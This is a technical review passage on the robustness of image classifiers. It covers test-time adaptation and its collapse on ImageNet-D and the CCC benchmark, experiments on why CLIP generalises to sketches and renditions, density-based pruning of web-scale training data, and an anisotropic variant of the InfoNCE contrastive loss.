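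Adaptation has drawbacks even where it works. The adapted networks were overconfident. The average gap between ResNet-50's confidence and its accuracy on ImageNet-C grew from 2.3 to 10.6 points. Adapting to the most severe corruptions also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 74.2% to 69.8%.

### ImageNet-D

By 2021 the best adapted models were doing well on the usual tests, so Rusak and colleagues built a harder one, *ImageNet-D* (Rusak, 2022). It uses pictures in six styles, or domains, from an existing collection called DomainNet, and can test any network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Of DomainNet's 345 classes, 164 overlap with ImageNet, and the team matched these to 463 ImageNet categories. Any of 39 kinds of bird therefore counts as correct for "bird", and any of 132 breeds for "dog". They matched the names by program and then corrected errors by hand, such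 as hot dogs filed under dogs. An unrelated 2024 dataset, also called *ImageNet-D*, uses pictures from image generators.

The error rates below are before and after adaptation with robust pseudo-labels.

| Domain | EfficientNet-L2 before | After | ResNet-50 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 29.2 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| Paintings | 42.7 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 57.8 |
| Clip art | 45.0 | 37.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
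| Sketches | 56.4 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Infographics | 77.9 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| Quick drawings | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

Self-learning helped with the four easier styles, but it made EfficientNet-L2 much worse on infographics. On average across all six styles, measured relative to AlexNet, the adapted EfficientNet-L2 was no better than the unadapted one. Rusak and colleagues suspect that pseudo-labels are too poor to learn from when a network starts with such a high error rate. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since ResNet-50 started with an even higher error rate on infographics and still improved. The two networks also adapted under different settings, with batches of 8 images for EfficientNet-L2 and 128 for ResNet-50.

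Many of the mistakes made sense because they described the picture's style instead of its subject. ResNet-50 tended to call clip art "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". EfficientNet-L2's error rate on real photographs is 29.2%, compared with 11.6% on ImageNet. This result is harder to interpret because more than two thirds of ResNet-50's errors on these photographs were labels for things outside the 164 classes, and some of those labels may correctly name another object in the picture.

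### Collapse over long runs

Rusak and colleagues knew that self-learning could make a model worse if it continued for too long. With a high learning rate (the size of each update), entropy minimisation raised ResNet-50's mCE from 72.5% after one pass through the tuning images to 131.2% after five. They avoided this by using the tuning corruptions to choose the learning rate and stopping point, but warned that the same choices might not suit every shift in practice.

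The paper also includes a theory of stability, mainly by Luisa Eck and Schneider. It reduces the network to a linear classifier with two data points and asks whether the classifier can settle at a score of zero, where it cannot tell the classes apart. The answer depends on the temperatures $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$, numbers that divide the student's and teacher's scores and so control how confident each prediction is. Under entropy minimisation, a small score near zero grows at a rate proportional to

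$$\frac{1}{\tau_s}\left(\frac{2}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right)$$

This is positive when $\tau_s>\tau_t/2$, so the classifier moves away from zero. The standard setting, with both temperatures at 1, meets this condition, so the theory rules out a collapse into permanently uncertain predictions. It still allows the network to become very confident about the wrong classes, which is the failure that later researchers describe.

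*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed how common the problem is. Bethge was a co-author and Rusak gave feedback, so this criticism came from the same Tübingen circle. Earlier tests had restarted the network for each corruption or were too short. The new test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), feeds a network 7.5 million images in a row, with one corruption gradually replacing another, much as fog turns to rain. A model has collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy at the three levels of difficulty.

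| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Corrected statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Schneider and Rusak's more powerful 2021 method collapses but their simpler 2020 method does not, probably because the simpler method recomputes its statistics for each batch, so errors don't carry over, whereas self-learning builds each update on the last. Press and colleagues tested robust pseudo-labels with a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate that Rusak and colleagues had chosen for this network. High rates hasten collapse, so a lower one might have delayed it, though Tent collapsed at a much lower rate.

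EATA, which penalises changes to important weights, was the only recent method to avoid collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it performed worse than the unadapted model. Press and colleagues propose a very simple remedy called RDumb, which adapts the network by a form of entropy minimisation and returns it to its original state every 1,000 updates. The resets do little harm because adaptation is fast. In their tests, RDumb reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates, so the network spends most of each cycle near its peak.

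### Work in 2026

Resetting has become the standard that recent papers try to improve on. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue that resetting on a fixed schedule ignores the actual risk of collapse and discards useful learning. Their method tracks how far a network's predictions concentrate on a few classes, which is a sign of approaching collapse. When the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and resets more of them if the rise is large. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard version of CCC. This is presumably a relative gain, since RDumb with ResNet-50 classifies fewer than one in ten of those images correctly.

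*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also finds sharp drops in accuracy after each of RDumb's resets. It shows that long-run failure also occurs without artificial corruptions, on ImageNet-R and on DomainNet, the source of ImageNet-D. Some methods fail even though their teacher is a slowly changing average of past students, which should have made them more stable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in forecasting models that adapt to weather data.

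Speed is a more practical obstacle. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine adaptation methods, including corrected batch statistics, on ImageNet-C under time limits. An unadapted ResNet-50 takes about 39 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images on the graphics card used in these tests. Six of the nine methods must also compute gradients, which adds time, and in a moving car this delay may matter as much as the gain in accuracy.

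## Does training on web-scale data make models general?

Most of the methods described so far start from a network trained on ImageNet and try to make it work better on unfamiliar pictures. CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, made some of that effort look unnecessary. One of its networks turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the caption. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each category, and picks the closest.

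ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, correctly classifies 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 28% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set with the same categories. A small CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classifies 63% of the photographs and 49% of the drawings.

But the web is full of drawings, so they may not be a distribution shift for CLIP. Rusak co-wrote two papers on this problem, both led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan in Tübingen.

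### Removing the lookalikes

The simplest explanation for CLIP's performance is that it may have already seen near copies of the test images in training. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on test images that had close neighbours in LAION. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when nothing in LAION was very similar, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate.

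That is only a correlation, since common objects drawn in a common way may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. To test the cause, they removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again:

1. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without its many internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. The measure $s$ was the cosine similarity of two embeddings from an existing CLIP model, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way.
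3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. In symbols, an image $x$ goes if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

If the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, pruning removes a LAION sketch of another violin at 0.8 but keeps a sketch of a trumpet at 0.5. For each test image, the pruned LAION then contains nothing closer than the closest ImageNet picture, but it is still more than a hundred times larger than ImageNet.

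| Lookalikes removed | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Of all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Without the lookalikes, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell slightly, to 44.8%. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches fairly well, and a network that gets 68% of the photographs right should get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP had beaten that prediction by 36 points, and the lookalikes account for about 5 of them.

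One weakness is that a CLIP model measured the similarity, so any lookalikes it missed stayed in the training set. A larger CLIP model gave similar rankings, which is somewhat reassuring, but it may miss the same lookalikes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also pointed out a more important limit. Their rule removes sketches that are close to a test image but leaves plenty of others. To remove them all, they would have needed a program that could reliably recognize sketches.

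### Removing a whole style

The next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), supplied that program. It divided pictures by texture into natural images and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. A picture that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as natural, even if it was blurry or had a watermark, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, were "ambiguous".

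One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the first label for 93% of these images. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set them strictly enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions.

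Strict filtering kept 57 million of the 200 million images as natural (LAION-Natural) and 16 million as renditions (LAION-Rendition), and discarded the other 64%. The test sets needed cleaning too. For example, 111 of 1,000 images from DomainNet's "real" photographs were renditions.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned test sets.

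| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The random sample is not a perfect comparison, because it also contains ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks. The mixed sets avoid this problem, since they differ from LAION-Natural only in having renditions in place of some photographs. That change alone more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about a point.

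Training on more photographs did not close the gap. The team repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 million to 57 million images, and on most rendition tests the model trained only on photographs stayed about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. They expect the same at larger scales, which is plausible, but 57 million images is far fewer than the full LAION contains. They also did not control which objects appear in each set, so some of the benefit of adding renditions may come from the objects they show rather than their style.

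Photographs helped a little, in that models that started with more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. An equal mix of photographs and renditions gave the best or nearly the best overall accuracy, though the paper gives two conflicting ranges for the ideal ratio.

### Why the two results are compatible

The second result undercuts the first paper's suggestion that scale and diversity had taught CLIP more general features, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues present it as a direct challenge to the first result. The measurements don't conflict, however. When the team ran the new classifiers on the 2023 training set, which had no lookalikes of any of the six test sets, they found at least 11 million clear renditions still in it. The first experiment had removed sketches that resembled the test images but left CLIP millions of others to learn from.

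The first paper therefore rules out near-copies as the main reason for CLIP's success. The second shows that photographs alone, however many, don't teach a model to recognise drawings. CLIP can recognise a sketch unlike any it has seen, as long as it has seen many sketches. On this evidence, training on web data makes a model robust to styles that are common on the web, but there is much less assurance that the model will handle images that are rare there, such as those from a new kind of medical scanner.

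Neither experiment shows what happens in between, for example whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this at the University of Freiburg in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles and categories from DomainNet, the collection behind Rusak's ImageNet-D. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same group of sketches.

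| Training data | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other categories on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no DomainNet sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, and sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

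Adding paintings, clip art and other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, so CLIP can carry something over to a style it has hardly seen. Adding sketches of some of the categories on the answer list lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut, in which the model learns to assign every sketch to a category it has seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of categories not on the answer list, the drop disappeared and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This supports their explanation, though those sketches also came from a different dataset.

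CLIP trained on the best of these mixtures still scored 7 points lower than when it was trained on sketches of the tested categories themselves. It failed on quick drawings however varied its training data was, as the adapted networks had on those in ImageNet-D.

### Choosing which images to keep

If the mix of images matters so much, it may be possible to train on fewer of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023 when they trained CLIP on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six test sets. Its average accuracy on those tests was 50.7%, compared with 51.1% after training on the full dataset. But this method needs the test images in advance, and the selection suits only tests similar to those six. In some cases, removing the images most similar to ImageNet's improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers.

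*Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (Abbas, Rusak and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, developed during Rusak's internship at Meta, for choosing training images without looking at the tests. It builds on a method by Sorscher and colleagues, who grouped ImageNet's images by similarity and discarded the most typical ones in each group, reasoning that a network learns very little from the thousandth ordinary photograph of a golden retriever. The new method, density-based pruning, also sets how many images to keep from each group.

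1. **Remove duplicates.** This cuts a LAION dataset of 440 million pairs to 277 million. Otherwise copies of the same picture would dominate many groups, and typical would just mean often copied.
2. **Embed.** A pretrained vision model, DINOv2, turns each picture into 1,024 numbers. Captions play no part in this step, since embeddings of the images alone worked best.
3. **Cluster.** The standard k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into 500 clusters, each with a centre, or centroid.
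4. **Score each cluster.** The spread $d_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance of a cluster's pictures from their centroid. The isolation $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from that centroid to the 20 nearest others. Their product is the cluster's complexity, $C_j = d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j}$.
5. **Set the quotas.** With $k$ clusters and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, cluster $j$ should supply a share

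$$P_j=\frac{\exp(C_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(C_i/\tau)}$$

of the $N$ pictures in the final dataset.

6. **Pick the pictures.** Within each cluster, the method keeps those farthest from the centroid, which are the least typical.

For example, a varied, isolated cluster might have $d_{\text{intra}}=0.6$ and $d_{\text{inter}}=0.5$, while a tight cluster with close neighbours might have $d_{\text{intra}}=0.4$ and $d_{\text{inter}}=0.25$. Their complexities are 0.30 and 0.10. The difference divided by $\tau$ is 2, so the first cluster gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as many pictures as the second.

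A cluster may hold fewer pictures than its quota. The program then finds the numbers $x_j$ closest to the quotas by minimising $\sum_j (x_j-P_jN)^2$. The $x_j$ must add up to $N$, and each must lie between 1 and the size of its cluster.

The table shows how well CLIP performed after training on the resulting datasets. Training compute is relative to that of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M.

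| Training data | Pairs | Training cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP's LAION-400M | 400 million | 100% | 62.9% | 73.4% | 52.7% |
| Source dataset, unpruned | 440 million | 99% | 64.1% | 72.3% | 53.0% |
| Duplicates removed | 277 million | 69% | 64.3% | 73.0% | 53.1% |
| Pruned | 222 million | 55% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 53.1% |
| Pruned | 166 million | 42% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 51.6% |
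| Pruned | 112 million | 28% | 64.1% | 68.8% | 49.8% |

Pruning the source dataset to 112 million pairs kept ImageNet accuracy the same with a quarter of the data. Abbas and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the model beats OpenCLIP on ImageNet by 1.1 points with 27.7% of the training. A model trained on the unpruned dataset, which other researchers had already filtered for informative captions, beats OpenCLIP by the same margin.

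It also made the model less general. Compared with the unpruned source, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on ImageNet-R and by about 3 points on average across the 38 tests. It fell from 75% to 55% on a set of car models, and from 37% to 9% on handwritten digits, which is no better than guessing. The 222-million set looks like the better choice, as it nearly halves the training compute and leaves average accuracy unchanged.

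Abbas and colleagues attribute part of the loss to shorter training. When they trained longer on the 166-million set, accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet rose by 0.9 points. Mayilvahanan's results suggest that pruning may also have contributed to the loss by changing the balance between photographs and renditions, but nobody has reported checking this.

The quotas seem to help. At 112 million pairs, density-based pruning beat the method by Sorscher and colleagues by 1.2 points on the 38-test average. It was also tested on DataComp, a public contest in choosing training data, where every entrant trains for the same length of time. There, density-based pruning beat the previous best on ImageNet (33.35% to 33.00%), but its overall average was lower.

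### What contrastive training throws away

A model's generality also depends on what its training method leads it to learn. CLIP uses contrastive learning, and *InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) examines the theory behind that method. Rusak led the project and ran the experiments. The paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

In the version for pictures alone, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, blurring or changing the colours. These are a positive pair. Copies of other photographs serve as negatives. The encoder $f$ turns each copy into a list of numbers of length one, and training minimises the InfoNCE loss

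$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are the pair, the $x_i^-$ are the negatives and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the encoder places the pair close together and the negatives far away. CLIP uses much the same loss, with a picture and its caption as the pair.

In 2021, Roland Zimmermann, a co-author of Rusak's noise-training paper, and colleagues analysed this loss by assuming that a set of hidden factors, such as an object's shape, position and colour, generates every image. They proved that, under certain other assumptions, an encoder that minimises the loss recovers all of these factors up to a simple rotation. In practice, encoders lose information about some of them.

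Rusak and co-authors traced the mismatch to one assumption, that all the factors vary equally between the two images of a pair. Real alterations don't work like that. Changing the colours transforms a dog's hue and leaves its breed alone. They therefore let each hidden factor $z_i$ vary by its own amount:

$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\,(z_i^+-z_i)^2\Big)$$

A large $\lambda_i$ means that the factor hardly changes within a pair, like breed, and a small one means that it changes a lot, like hue. Their new loss, AnInfoNCE, is anisotropic, meaning that it treats directions differently. It replaces the similarity $f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau$ with

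$$-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\,\big(f_i(x)-f_i(x')\big)^2$$

and learns the weights $\hat\lambda_i$ along with the encoder. If all the weights equal one number $\lambda$, this is the old loss again. For lists of length one, the squared distance is $2-2f(x)\cdot f(x')$, so the constant cancels and $\tau=1/(2\lambda)$. Rusak and colleagues proved that the new loss recovers all the factors even when they vary by different amounts.

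The new loss worked as predicted on artificial data. A generator turned ten hidden factors, each varying by a different amount, into images of digits. The new loss recovered 99.7% of the variation in the factors, while the standard loss recovered 77.4%.

There was a trade-off on real photographs. The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's output whether a picture had been altered, for example in brightness or hue. Guessing would give 50%.

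| Dataset | Loss | Correct category | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

With the new loss, the encoder kept more information about each picture but became worse at identifying what was in it, by 9 points on ImageNet. To find out why, Rusak and co-authors went back to simpler images and changed only how they made the pairs. The trade-off appeared when they used crops, blurs and other alterations, but not when they varied the hidden factors directly. On computer-rendered objects, a single type of alteration caused no trade-off, but a combination did.

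Using only one type of alteration doesn't work well for real photographs. With colour changes alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.9% to 48.6%. The likely explanation is that combined alterations shift the hidden factors in ways the formula above doesn't describe. In one test on digits, the changes formed two separate clusters instead of a single bell-shaped one.

Rusak and colleagues suggest that this kind of lost detail also explains why models built on CLIP do poorly at simple visual tasks and at matching attributes to the right objects, but they did not test this on CLIP. Their results also suggest that discarding hue and brightness may help an encoder name objects, so recovering that detail could make it worse at naming them.
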